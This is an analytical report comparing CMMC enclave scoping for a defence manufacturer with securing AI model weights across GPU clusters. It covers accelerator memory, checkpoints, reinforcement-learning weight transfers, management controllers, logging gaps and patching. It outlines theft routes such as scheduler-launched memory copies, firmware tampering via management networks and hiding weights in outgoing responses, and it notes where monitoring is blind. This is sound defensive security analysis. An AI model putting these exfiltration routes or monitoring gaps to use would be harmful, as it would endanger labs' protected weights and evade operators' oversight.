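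But the mill is still on the flat network. Camejo advises contractors to treat any asset that can connect to a CUI Asset as a Contractor Risk Managed Asset unless they can prove otherwise. On that reading, one cutting program brings the whole office back into scope. The company would have 415 assets to account for, 43 more than if it had never built the enclave. An assessor would probably notice quickly, because the company sells machined parts and its inventory lists no machine that could make them. The company can fix this by deleting the program from the PC, disconnecting the mill from the network and carrying programs to it on an encrypted USB stick.

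Backups can have the same effect without anyone doing anything unusual. The office backup server copies every server at night, including the enclave's file server, and sends a second copy to rented cloud storage. Even if the copies are encrypted, the backup server becomes a CUI Asset on the office network, and the cloud provider has to meet the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or an equivalent. An assessor can uncover this by asking the company to restore a deleted drawing and watching where the copy comes from. One of the 110 requirements covers the confidentiality of backups, so the assessor should ask about them anyway.

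The manufacturer also pays an outside firm to maintain its servers, and the firm's technicians log in to the enclave with administrator rights. This is probably the normal arrangement, since the Defense Department assumes in its cost estimates that small companies outsource their IT. The Department lists such technicians as Security Protection Assets. If the firm keeps the enclave's passwords or settings on its own systems, its services are in scope too. The technicians can read any drawing on the servers they maintain, and so could someone who broke into the firm. An assessor would compare the list of administrator accounts with the list of employees, then ask for the customer responsibility matrix, which the manufacturer may never have requested.

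Finally, a purchasing clerk needs a price for heat treatment. An engineer sends the clerk a drawing through the transfer server, and the clerk emails it to a supplier from an ordinary office account. The mail server, the clerk's PC and the supplier now all have a copy. Camejo reports that contractors often wrongly exclude assets that handle CUI only briefly, rarely or in small amounts. An assessor may find no sign of the problem in the company's documents. The transfer server's log would show a file going to someone who isn't one of the 30 users, but it would be quicker to ask the clerk how the company gets its quotes.

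All five habits could begin the day after a successful assessment, and the next assessment might be three years away. The yearly affirmation should expose them, but only if the official who signs it checks for them. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants CMMC to be more dynamic and less focused on assessments at a single point in time.

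### How often scoping goes wrong

There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how often contractors draw the boundary in the wrong place. The nearest evidence is on whether they meet the requirements at all. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from Congress's audit office, cites a 2019 finding by the Defense Department's inspector general that contractors did not consistently protect CUI as required. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to CSIS. That sample is small, and a company can fail on passwords or training even if its boundary is correct.

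Government assessors had examined 357 organisations, including the department's major prime contractors, by the time the rule came out in 2024. The assessors' records would be the best place to look for a rate of scoping errors, although 357 is a tiny share of the roughly 220,000 companies in the industry and prime contractors are not typical of it.

The department's request for comments this summer gives a larger sample. Hive Systems reports that internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 from the defence industry, and that respondents frequently mentioned uncertainty about what information they had to protect. This sample is less reliable, though, because respondents chose to write in and many had a complaint.

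Industry surveys mostly measure how ready companies feel. ExecutiveGov cites an October 2025 report by CyberSheath that put the share of fully prepared contractors at about 1%. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two surveys from August, one by CyberSheath and one by Kiteworks. CyberSheath sells compliance services and Kiteworks sells software for sharing sensitive files, so both gain if contractors believe they are behind. TrustedSec, Camejo's employer, also sells CMMC advice, and Camejo's list of common mistakes gives no numbers. The list is still useful because anyone can check the mistakes against the regulation.

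A scope can also be too large. CSIS reports that prime contractors increasingly demand Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work doesn't currently involve CUI, because the primes are unsure whether they will need to share some later. Marking too many documents as CUI can also enlarge the scope, since each wrongly marked document can bring another system into the boundary. Assessors have little reason to object to a scope that is too large, so these errors may be more common than the ones they catch.

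### Scope and attack surface

The main criticism of enclaves is that their scope only determines what will be assessed, while an attacker can start anywhere. The manufacturer has 372 devices outside its boundary, including the 30 laptops its engineers use to access every drawing, and CMMC Level 2 sets no requirements for any of them. The company may also stop spending money on these devices, since nobody will check them.

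Some of what attackers want is outside the enclave. Between January 2020 and February 2022, US agencies observed Russian state-sponsored hackers regularly targeting American defence contractors. The Department of Defense's account of these attacks says that internal documents and emails can help an adversary adjust its military plans and find people to recruit. The manufacturer's office mail would contain delivery dates, the names of the engineers on each programme and complaints about parts that failed inspection. Much of that isn't CUI, though some may be CUI that nobody marked.

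Defenders of enclaves answer that a small area is easier to watch. On the flat network, any of 372 devices may connect to the engineering file server, so someone looking for an intruder has to pick out one odd connection among thousands of normal ones. The enclave has two ordinary ways in, the gateway and the transfer server, and 30 people who should be using them. Because the virtual desktops are identical, the company can list the programs allowed to run on them and block the rest. Doing the same on 280 office PCs would bring constant complaints.

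The office probably handles federal contract information, so it would still have to meet the 15 basic requirements of Level 1. Camejo says most contractors apply those across their whole environment.

The defenders seem right about the theft of the whole file store, provided the enclave is really separate from the office network. If it relies on the office domain controllers, an intruder who gains control of the office network from a receptionist's PC can log in as any engineer who has no independent second factor. If the enclave has its own identity service, the same intruder has to take over an engineer's laptop, wait for the engineer to log in and copy what appears on the screen.

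Scoping the assessment would have revealed this weakness, because the rules for Security Protection Assets depend on what a system can do. The criticism is stronger where CMMC relies on something other than capability. CMMC treats Contractor Risk Managed Assets lightly because of a policy and Specialized Assets lightly because securing them is impractical, and an attacker benefits from both.

### Few users, little movement, separable support

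The manufacturer can repair all five failures cheaply. It adds an identity server and a backup server to the enclave, gives the purchasing clerk a virtual desktop, takes the mill off the network, and replaces the outside firm with its own two administrators to run the enclave. The scope is then 47 assets, four more than in the original plan. Three features of the company make these repairs cheap, and an enclave elsewhere would need the same features for its repairs to be cheap.

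Only 30 of the company's 400 staff need the information, or 31 after the repairs. With 300 users, the enclave would need 300 virtual desktops and about 20 servers to run them, and its scope would be around 331 assets, not much below the company's original 372. An intruder could also use any of 300 people's laptops to get in, and watching them would be about as hard as watching the office.

Engineers can view drawings through the gateway, which shows them a picture without releasing the file, so files cross the enclave boundary only when a customer sends a drawing, a supplier needs one, or a machinist needs a cutting program. At twenty transfers a day, a person can check each one. But if all 40 machine tools needed new controlled programs every hour, carrying them on USB sticks would be impractical, and the company would have to connect the tools to the enclave. That would raise the scope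 to 86 assets, including 40 machines the company cannot fully secure.

The manufacturer can separate the support systems from the rest of the company. A second identity service for 31 people and a second backup server are modest expenses, and neither depends on anything in the office. Separating the people who run these systems is harder. The manufacturer has enough IT staff to assign two administrators to the enclave. A company with a single IT employee can give that person a second account and workstation, but anyone who deceives or bribes that employee still gets into both networks.

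## Tracing where the weights go during training and serving

A lab can trace a model's weights the way a contractor traces CUI, from the start of training through serving customers, and list every machine that holds them in readable form. That includes any machine with unencrypted weights in memory or on disk, and any machine with both the encrypted weights and the key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in its Weight Enclave, an isolated subnetwork that holds the protected models and every system that reads their weights.

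### The four zones of an AI data centre

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which NIST published in July 2026 as the draft SP 800-239, divides an AI data center's computing environment into four zones adapted from an earlier NIST design for scientific supercomputers. The draft analyzes threats to prepare for later guidelines. It sets no requirements and leaves the building, its power and its cooling to a separate effort. The last column of the table is based on what the machines in each zone do.

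| Zone | What it contains | Where weights appear |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Servers with accelerators, and the fabric that joins them | In accelerator memory, and often in the servers' ordinary memory |
| Data storage | Local disks, file systems, and object storage, which keeps huge numbers of files cheaply | In checkpoints and finished models |
| Access | Login services, the AI gateway that receives customers' requests, and data transfer nodes that move files in and out | Only when a transfer node moves a model |
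| Management | Job schedulers, identity services, configuration tools, monitoring | Normally nowhere, but this zone controls the machines that hold them |

### How much room a trillion weights take

A model with one trillion weights, the size of Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2, takes up 2 TB per copy at 16 bits per weight, a common format for training. At 8 bits, which is common for serving, a copy takes up 1 TB. RAND (2024) advises labs to assume that a thief would settle for 4 bits, or 500 GB here, because models still perform decently at that precision.

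Training needs much more memory. It computes a gradient for each weight, a number that shows which way and how strongly to change it. The usual method, Adam, also keeps two running averages per weight, and the software keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weights. According to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), the master copy and the averages take 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB for the example. A 16-bit working copy and 32-bit gradients add 6 TB. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) gives 16 bytes per weight instead of 18 because it counts gradients at 16 bits. A thief needs only the working copy or the master copy, not the gradients or averages.

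Each accelerator in Nvidia's GB200 systems has 192 GB of memory, so 11 of them can hold a 2 TB copy of the weights for serving. The older H100 has 80 GB, so the same copy needs 25. Training requires at least 94 GB200 accelerators to hold the 18 TB, and more in practice because activations, the model's intermediate results, also take up memory. In Nvidia's example using DeepSeek-V3, a 685-billion-weight model, activations took up about two-thirds of the required memory before any memory-saving techniques. At that proportion, the trillion-weight model would need about 270 accelerators.

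### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Since no accelerator can hold the whole model, the training software divides the work, usually by combining several methods:

- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of accelerators some of the model's layers. Each group passes its activations to the next.
- Tensor parallelism cuts individual tables of weights into pieces. Each accelerator computes part of a result, and they combine the parts over the fabric.
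- Expert parallelism suits models made of many small sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few process any given piece of text. Different accelerators hold different experts and exchange the text's activations.
- Data parallelism repeats the whole arrangement on more accelerators. Each copy of the model processes different text, and the copies then average their gradients so that they stay identical.

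Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights to process each token (a word or part of a word). The next token may need different experts (groups of weights), so all the weights have to stay in accelerator memory, and the 97% not in use can't be kept somewhere safer.

Accelerators exchange data almost continuously. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts, and each layer sends activations out and back, which makes 116 exchanges to process a batch of text and another 116 to compute the gradients. Within a rack, Nvidia's NVLink connections move up to 1.8 TB per second for each accelerator, while a typical link between servers carries about 50 GB per second. Before optimisation, the expert exchanges take around 20% of training time if they stay within one rack and 40% to 60% if they cross between servers. A contractor's firewall might inspect this traffic, which would slow training further.

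Activations and gradients make up much of the traffic, but the weights cross the fabric too. With data parallelism, each copy of the model can hold a share of the 12 TB of master weights and averages, update that share, and send the new weights to the other copies after every training step. Another common method, fully sharded data parallelism, spreads even the working copy across accelerators, which collect each layer's weights just before using them. Someone who recorded every gradient could in principle also recompute the weights, given the starting values and the update rule.

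A thief who copied the memory of one accelerator would get only a small fraction of the model's weights. In one of Nvidia's layouts for DeepSeek-V3, 256 accelerators share the model, and each holds four of the 256 experts in a quarter of the layers. Splitting the weights this way offers limited protection, because the scheduler that starts the training program on all 256 accelerators could also start a program that copies their memory.

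### Checkpoints and ordinary memory

Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware at the largest sites fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed server can halt a training run of several weeks. Labs therefore save checkpoints often. Resuming training where it stopped requires the averages as well as the weights, so each checkpoint takes up about 12 TB in the example. A lab that kept one a day for 90 days would have about 1.1 PB of checkpoints, and a thief could run any of them, though the early ones would be poor models.

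Nvidia's Megatron Core has every training process write its own part of the checkpoint directly to storage. Every training server therefore needs write access to the checkpoint store, and read access to resume training. Megatron Core can also load a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of accelerators from the one that saved it, so a thief would not have to reproduce the lab's layout. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system with strong access and integrity controls.

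Weights also spread into the servers' ordinary memory, which a contractor's method would cover because it counts memory as storage. To free accelerator memory, Megatron Core can move the master weights and averages to the server's main memory after each update and fetch them back before the next. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a system in which every training server copies the full weights into a buffer in main memory. Each server then holds the whole model, although each of its accelerators may hold only a fragment. Unless special hardware prevents it, the server's operating system and administrators can read that buffer.

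### Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

After pretraining, labs fine-tune the model, increasingly with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts and training adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. *WeightBridge* (2026) reports that modern systems typically use one training engine and several inference engines, which are groups of accelerators that generate the attempts. Each inference engine needs the new weights whenever training changes them.

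In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sends about 260 GB of weights after every step to six engines, which use 24 accelerators in total. An update took 15 to 18 seconds, but sending the data to each receiving server took only about 0.7 seconds, at roughly 390 GB per second. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes moving models of up to a trillion weights from 256 training accelerators to 128 inference accelerators in 1.3 seconds. At 8 bits per weight, training the example model for a thousand steps would send a petabyte of readable weights to each engine.

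Engineering choices affect how many machines receive the weights. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes physically separate pools of training and inference accelerators, with weights sent directly from one pool's accelerators to the other's, bypassing main memory and storage. This design can avoid some of the extra copies that RLBoost makes. RLBoost uses spare machines that a cloud provider can take back at short notice, and each new machine pulls the latest weights as soon as it joins, even though it might not have been in the lab's inventory an hour earlier.

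The fast method in *fabric-lib* also makes transfers harder to monitor. The sender writes directly into the receiving accelerators' memory without involving the receiving server's software. Monitoring software on that server may not record the transfer, so a lab that wants to track where its weights went has to log transfers on the sending side or in the network.

### Evaluation, interpretability and serving

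Most people who evaluate a model's capabilities need only its answers, so the weights can stay on the accelerators that run the model and off the evaluators' own computers. Interpretability researchers need more access because they study the model's internal workings. RAND found that popular software for interpretability and debugging gives full access to the weights. RAND's benchmark for SL2, the security level meant to stop a professional hacker, allows researchers to copy weights to separate servers if the lab either prevents copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, which is also meant to stop insiders, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production.

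RAND distinguished between internal use, a public service and installation on customers' premises, according to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*. Installation on customers' premises puts the weights on machines the lab doesn't run, so the lab is in roughly the same position as a contractor who has sent a drawing to a supplier.

For a public service, a server loads the weights from storage into its accelerators and keeps them there, because the model uses them to produce every token. The customer's request goes to the AI gateway in the access zone, which passes it to a suitable server and returns the answer. The gateway therefore needs no weights, although for some applications it sits inside the computing zone. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that when several users share an accelerator and the operator doesn't clear its memory properly after a job, the next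 user may be able to read the data left there, which could include weights.

### How many copies a fleet holds

Nvidia's current racks contain 72 accelerators. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) describes a cluster in Quebec of more than 10,000 accelerators in such racks. The newest generation, Vera Rubin, also has 72 per rack (Rojas, 2026, *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*).

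A fleet of 100,000 accelerators holds about 1,400 copies of the model at one copy per rack. This is a cautious figure for serving, because a GB200 rack has 13.8 TB of accelerator memory and could fit six 2 TB copies if the operator left little room for customers' conversations. The fleet would hold about 9,000 copies at 11 accelerators per copy. It would hold about 370 if all of it were used for pretraining, with 270 accelerators per copy.

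Actual clusters vary enormously in size:

- The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on 2,048 accelerators. At 72 per copy, that would be 28 copies.
- Nvidia's largest entry in a recent round of the MLPerf training benchmark used 10,240, as reported by Schilling, in *MLPerf Training v6.1*. That would be about 140 copies.
- Meta's Prometheus cluster has a million, according to Schilling, in *Meta Prometheus*, enough for nearly 14,000 copies.
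- SpaceXAI was nearing 1.44 million in total, as Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September. That would be 20,000 copies.

The larger figures are upper limits for this method of counting, because a company with a million accelerators also runs smaller models, experiments and older versions, and won't load its most valuable model onto every rack.

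### Testing the three conditions

The manufacturer's enclave was workable because few people needed the drawings, few files crossed the boundary, and the company could separate the support systems from the rest of its network.

If machines count as the users, the lab fails the first condition, because every accelerator that trains or serves the model needs its weights. The lab can exclude from the enclave the gateway, the stores of raw training text, the servers that prepare that text, and accelerators that run only less valuable models. The enclave must still include most of the equipment the lab bought for the model, and a thief needs only one of the 1,400 copies of the weights.

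Millions of customers and most evaluators can use the model through the gateway without access to the weights. The gateway reveals less than the manufacturer's virtual desktop, which still shows the engineer the drawing, while a customer sees only what the model wrote. Only some researchers and the engineers who run the clusters must read the weights, and the lab has some choice over how many there are. The accelerator servers also do a narrow range of work, so the lab can list the programs allowed to run on them, as the manufacturer did with its identical desktops. There are still many servers, but this makes them easier to monitor than the same number of office PCs.

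How often weights cross the enclave boundary depends on where the lab draws it. A boundary around each rack would not work, because pretraining sends gradients and updated weights between racks after every step, and reinforcement learning keeps sending out new copies. If the boundary surrounds the whole cluster, weights cross it only when the lab sends a finished model to another site or lets a researcher take a copy out, which is rare enough for people to approve each transfer. Requests and answers still cross constantly. They are mostly text and much smaller than the model, but an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in them, so the rate at which data leaves matters.

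A cluster-wide boundary is harder to maintain as clusters grow. Power and cooling limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond single data centres (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). If one training run spans several buildings, gradients must travel between them, and the lab must either extend the boundary over the long-distance links or accept constant traffic across it.

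The lab can easily meet part of the third condition, because a separate identity service, scheduler and backup system cost almost nothing compared with 100,000 accelerators. The difficulty is in the hardware and the software that keeps it running. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard that lets administrators restart the machine, change its start-up settings and install firmware even when the operating system has stopped. The controllers connect to the management zone over their own network. An intruder on that network could install altered firmware on a server and use it to reach the weights in memory, so the management network belongs inside the boundary, along with the staff and tools that use it.

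Labs also have to bring in new code from outside, often quickly. Arcee trained Trinity Large on newly released accelerators. Its engineers tested nightly builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and found that early builds did not fully support the chips and later ones performed worse on them. They also relied on updated firmware to reduce recurring faults. Attackers can exploit this need for outside code, as they did in December 2022 when they slipped a malicious component called torchtriton into PyTorch's software supply chain. The manufacturer could freeze the software on its 30 desktops for months, apart from security fixes. A lab that did the same on new hardware might have a slower or less reliable training run.

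## Classifying a GPU cluster by the CMMC categories

The manufacturer sorted its 372 devices before deciding where to put a boundary, and a lab can do the same with a cluster. No agency has classified a GPU cluster this way, and no assessor has reason to, because weights are not normally CUI. Sorting the devices would still show a lab how much equipment an enclave could leave out and which of the 110 requirements are hard to meet on a cluster.

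The classification below treats weights as if they were CUI and uses the Level 2 categories. It assumes that the lab owns the cluster and uses it to train and serve one valuable model.

### Sorting the equipment

| Equipment | Category | Reason | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | CUI Asset | Their memory holds weights during training and serving | An idle accelerator holds no weights, but the scheduler can load them at any moment |
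| Host servers | CUI Asset | They load weights from storage and often keep a copy in main memory | Special hardware can stop a server's own software from reading the weights, but encrypted CUI is still CUI |
| Network cards | CUI Asset | They send weights and gradients between servers | Some also run firewall software, so they protect the cluster too |
| Switches | CUI Asset | Weights pass through them on the way to other servers | They may carry only encrypted weights |
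| Checkpoint storage | CUI Asset | It keeps complete copies of the model | The lab may encrypt the checkpoints and keep the keys elsewhere |
| Job scheduler | Security Protection Asset | It decides who may use which accelerators | It never holds the weights but can start a program that copies them |
| Management controllers | Security Protection Asset | They control each server's firmware and start-up settings | A lab could claim that they are Contractor Risk Managed Assets |
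| Identity service | Security Protection Asset | It checks logins to the cluster | The rest of the company usually relies on it too |
| Code-deployment pipeline | Security Protection Asset | It checks new code and installs it on the servers | A pipeline without checks has no security function but still controls what runs next to the weights |
| Logging | Security Protection Asset | It collects evidence of intrusions | A crashing program may write part of its memory, including weights, into the logs |
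| Researchers' laptops | Out-of-Scope Asset, if screen-only | Researchers can see code and results without receiving weights | A laptop becomes a CUI Asset if its user can download a checkpoint |
| AI gateway | Out-of-Scope Asset, if another device guards the boundary | It passes on requests and answers, not weights | If it blocks requests to protect the cluster, it is a Security Protection Asset |
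| Data-preparation nodes | Out-of-Scope Asset, if separated | They clean raw text and don't need the model | If the lab uses a model to filter or write training text, these nodes hold that model's weights |
| Power and cooling controls | Specialized Asset | They are operational technology, and a link to the management network gives them a route to the servers | On an isolated network they would be out of scope, because they cannot hold weights |

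Snodgrass (2026), in the security consultant's newsletter *CMMC Update*, reads the Defense Department's recent answers to mean that routers and switches inside the boundary are CUI Assets even when they carry only encrypted CUI. The contractor then has to address every requirement for each device, but need not implement them all. A switch between two of the lab's racks would therefore be in scope, but a telephone company's equipment between two data centres would not, because it is outside the boundary.

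A lab that counts only readable weights, as in the earlier tracing, can leave out a storage system that holds encrypted checkpoints but no keys. Under CMMC, that system is still a CUI Asset.

CMMC fits the management controllers least well. Its categories depend mainly on whether an asset handles the information or protects it, but an attacker also looks for assets that control the machines holding it. A lab could argue that a management controller is a Contractor Risk Managed Asset, because the controller could obtain weights by installing altered firmware but company policy forbids that. A Level 2 assessor would then normally only read about the controllers in the system security plan, although an intruder who reached their network might be able to take over every server. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the systems that would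 give an attacker control of everything else.

Level 3 closes this gap by treating such assets as CUI Assets. A lab worried about state attackers should therefore classify its management controllers as CUI Assets, even if it follows the Level 2 procedure for everything else.

A lab might also try to classify its accelerators as Specialized Assets, arguing that nobody can fully secure them. An assessor would then only review documentation about them. This would probably fail, because an accelerator that trains commercial models isn't any of the five types in the regulation. The eCFR also has a related enduring exception for systems where full compliance isn't feasible, such as medical devices and test equipment. The contractor only has to document the circumstances in its plan. Since the listed examples aren't exhaustive, a lab could ask for an exception to one requirement, such as inspecting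 traffic between accelerators, but an exception for the whole computing zone would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

### How much an enclave leaves out

Nearly all of the computing zone falls into the CUI Asset category. Only data preparation, the websites and other front ends of the lab's products, and screen-only laptops can plausibly come out of scope. Power and cooling controls might also come out of scope if the lab isolates them completely.

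A fleet of 100,000 accelerators in Nvidia's current racks has about 25,000 servers, at four accelerators each. Suppose the lab also has 3,000 servers for data preparation and product front ends, and 5,000 staff with laptops. Taking those 3,000 servers and the laptops out of scope removes 8,000 of 33,000 machines, or about a quarter, compared with nearly nine-tenths for the manufacturer's enclave. The lab's saving is an even smaller share of cost, because a laptop costs far less than a server with four accelerators.

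Assessing 25,000 servers need not be 25,000 times as hard as assessing one, because identical machines may share one description in the plan. If the servers have no disks and all start from the same software image, an assessor can examine the image. This can reveal a flaw the lab built into every server, but not a change an intruder made to a single server.

The assessment scope includes the support systems the cluster relies on and the people who administer them, even if those systems also serve the rest of the company. A lab's identity service probably also handles its email accounts, and the same pipeline may install code for both the training cluster and the mobile app. A separate code pipeline would need little extra hardware, but engineers would have to get every useful change approved twice, once on each side of the boundary.

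Renting the cluster changes who is in scope, because the provider runs the management controllers and usually the network that connects them. For rented physical servers, Department of Defense slides base the boundary on how isolated the customer's enclave is from the rest of the provider's infrastructure. If the provider manages every customer's servers over one network, its management systems and technicians belong in the lab's scope. If the provider has built a dedicated management network for the lab, the boundary can stop at that network. A cloud service would instead have to meet the FedRAMP Moderate baseline, but meeting it is only weak evidence about whether a state attacker could reach the weights.

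### Requirements that are hard to meet on a cluster

Operators of scientific supercomputers have met many of the same difficulties. To address them, NIST published SP 800-234, a security overlay for high-performance computing, in final form in May 2026 (Guo, Licata et al., 2026). An overlay adjusts a general standard for one kind of system. This one adjusts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems, which has low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a breach would do. The overlay starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls, with the stated aim of providing "practical, performance-conscious" guidance.

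The public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) explains each adjustment it makes to the moderate baseline. It starts with the baseline's 287 controls, adds one that limits simultaneous sessions, and leaves 228 of the resulting 288 without comment. Most of the ordinary security programme therefore carries over to a supercomputer. The adjustments are mostly to controls that would otherwise slow the machine or interrupt a long job.

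SP 800-171 has the same problems, because NIST derived it largely from the moderate baseline. A lab could borrow solutions from the SP 800-234 overlay, but a CMMC assessor would not have to accept them, because the CMMC regulation does not incorporate the overlay.

SP 800-171 requires a contractor to encrypt CUI in transit unless physical safeguards protect it instead. Guo and colleagues say encryption inside the cluster may be impractical for now, and suggest private networks that outside traffic cannot reach. They think better hardware may solve this. If the cluster's network stays inside one locked building, a lab could argue that the locks and guards are the physical safeguard. This argument fails when a training run spans several buildings. Guo and Tomlinson warn that joining data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept the traffic.

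A lab could not make each rack a separate enclave just by encrypting all its fabric traffic, because the Department of War does not accept encryption alone as logical separation. The department does accept destroying the encryption key as a way to wipe a drive before reuse or disposal, which is useful to a lab that constantly replaces failed drives.

**Monitoring traffic.** Guo and colleagues note that the large, fast flows into and out of a supercomputer can overwhelm ordinary monitoring tools. They suggest inspecting a copy of the flow so that the original is not delayed. This could work at the edge of a cluster. Inside it, 100,000 accelerators that each send 50 GB per second produce 5 petabytes per second, and inspecting a copy would require a second network about as large as the first. The Foundation for American Innovation found that accelerator fabrics have no points at which to inspect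 traffic or enforce rules.

Inspecting traffic on the fabric might not help much anyway, because weights cross it all the time in normal training and their presence isn't evidence of theft. A record of which machines exchanged data, and how much, would be smaller and probably more useful. For example, it would stand out if a server that had never taken part in a training run received 2 TB from one that had.

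**Separating jobs.** SP 800-171 requires a contractor to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources. On a cluster, the shared resource is mainly accelerator memory. Guo and colleagues call for operators to clear this memory before the next user gets the accelerator, and to limit each user to the machines the scheduler has assigned them. Both measures are feasible. Limiting access this way makes the scheduler part of the security system, as in the table.

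Controlling which programs run is straightforward on the servers that handle customer requests but much harder on those that researchers use, because researchers write new programs every day. Guo and colleagues concede that a list of permitted software may be impractical where users develop their own, and suggest running such software without special privileges and keeping projects separate. But many research programs in a lab need to read the weights, so a program without special privileges can still copy them, as could an intruder with one researcher's account.

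**Patching.** A contractor has to correct security flaws promptly, but a training run can last for months. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that long jobs may outlast an organisation's patching deadline, and they leave the "special handling" to the operator. Under the CMMC rules in the eCFR, a flaw with a known fix can be a temporary deficiency, which the contractor records in a plan of action and which has no standard time limit. A lab could therefore postpone a patch until the end of a run and still comply.

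Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its first use by attackers has shrunk sharply since 2018, which is a reason to patch promptly. But pausing 100,000 accelerators for one hour costs $300,000 at an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour. A sensible compromise may be to patch servers when hardware failures take them out of service or force the training run to restart from a checkpoint. Patching can also create a compliance problem. The eCFR gives the example of government-validated encryption software whose patched version is no longer validated.

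**Logging.** A program that runs on thousands of servers may record the same event thousands of times. Guo and colleagues suggest removing duplicates, but they warn against cutting back on records of what administrators do. They also suggest logging the management zone in the most detail, then the access zone, and the storage and computing zones last. This order makes sense for a supercomputer, where an intruder is likely to enter through the management or access zone.

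This order of logging priorities is a poor fit for weights, because the complete copies are in the two zones that get the least logging. A lab should probably move checkpoint storage to the top of the list, since every read of a checkpoint matters and these reads are far less frequent than messages between accelerators. The lab also needs a reliable central log service, because servers without disks have nowhere else to keep their records. An intruder who could disable that service would leave little trace.

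SP 800-171 requires multi-factor authentication for access over a network, and the CMMC definition of a user includes a process that acts on a person's behalf. Read literally, the requirement could apply to each of the thousands of processes in a training job, which cannot perform steps such as pressing a security key. Guo and colleagues require multiple factors to enter the system and again to change identity, but not for connections between machines under the same identity. They also report that operators often set the time before a user must log in again "to infinity", because a new login would interrupt the work.

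The arrangement is reasonable for running the job, but someone who steals the job's credentials may be able to use them for as long as the job runs. A lab could reduce the damage by giving each job credentials that work only on that job's machines and can read only that job's checkpoints.

### What the gap analysis found

The overlay covers scientific computing in general. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examined how well widely used security standards suit data centres that train frontier models. The standards included SP 800-53, SP 800-171, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a common audit scheme for service companies. The main finding was that these standards were not designed with AI training in mind, although many of their controls remain essential.

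The central problem is that ordinary standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, while most traffic in a training cluster stays inside the cluster. The usual defences, such as dividing a network into segments and inspecting what passes between them, therefore do little inside the cluster, though they still work at its edge. A contractor's enclave depends on this kind of segmentation and inspection.

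The standards also leave some matters undefined or rely on others to handle them. They do not adequately cover checkpoints, and they have no shared vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run, so two labs could report the same attack in different terms. Few companies make the specialised hardware, so buyers have little leverage to demand better firmware. Outside classified facilities, standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, the signals that equipment leaks and that a nearby attacker can record.

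The foundation's recommended remedy is an overlay that starts from the high baseline of SP 800-53, which has 370 controls, rather than the 287-control moderate baseline that NIST chose for supercomputers. The high baseline seems the better starting point for weights that a state might want to steal, since the moderate one is for systems where a breach would have serious but not catastrophic effects. However, some of the extra controls would probably need their own exceptions on a cluster, and adding controls doesn't create inspection points where the hardware has none.

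The analysis compares documents without testing any clusters, and it covers only model-training data centres with one owner and one user. NIST's draft overlay likewise suggests that systems with several separate customers may need their own overlay. Neither document is a good fit for a rented cluster that serves the public.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft was open for comment until 25 September 2026. They intend to build on the supercomputer overlay when they write guidelines for AI data centres. The foundation concludes that, for now, a lab has to treat its cluster like an ordinary data centre or invent its own controls.

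### Classified clusters as a precedent

A cluster with a large scope may still be defensible. American national laboratories simulate nuclear weapons on supercomputers such as El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, which has roughly 44,000 accelerators. These simulations resemble training runs in the ways that make an enclave large. Their data is spread over the memory of thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange it, so a laboratory can't confine the secret to a few machines. Amazon and Microsoft also operate separate clouds for secret and top-secret government work.

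These operators put the whole system inside one accredited boundary, which means a government official has reviewed the system's security and accepted the remaining risk. The draft overlay, which staff from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia helped to write, takes a similar approach to internal connections, treating a cluster with all four zones as one component and connections between a job's processes on different machines as authorised. Defenders concentrate on the people, software and data that enter or leave. On this view, the lab would be wrong to judge an enclave by how many machines it contains, because the number of ways in matters more.

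This is a strong argument, and it explains why the manufacturer's nine-tenths reduction is the wrong target for a lab. The manufacturer wanted to avoid the cost of securing 262 office PCs, but a lab that has spent billions on accelerators can afford to secure all of them if guarding a few entrances is enough.

The precedent is limited because the classified systems follow their own rules, which neither CMMC nor the NIST overlay describes. CMMC excludes classified systems, and NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. A lab therefore cannot reproduce the laboratories' security by following either document.

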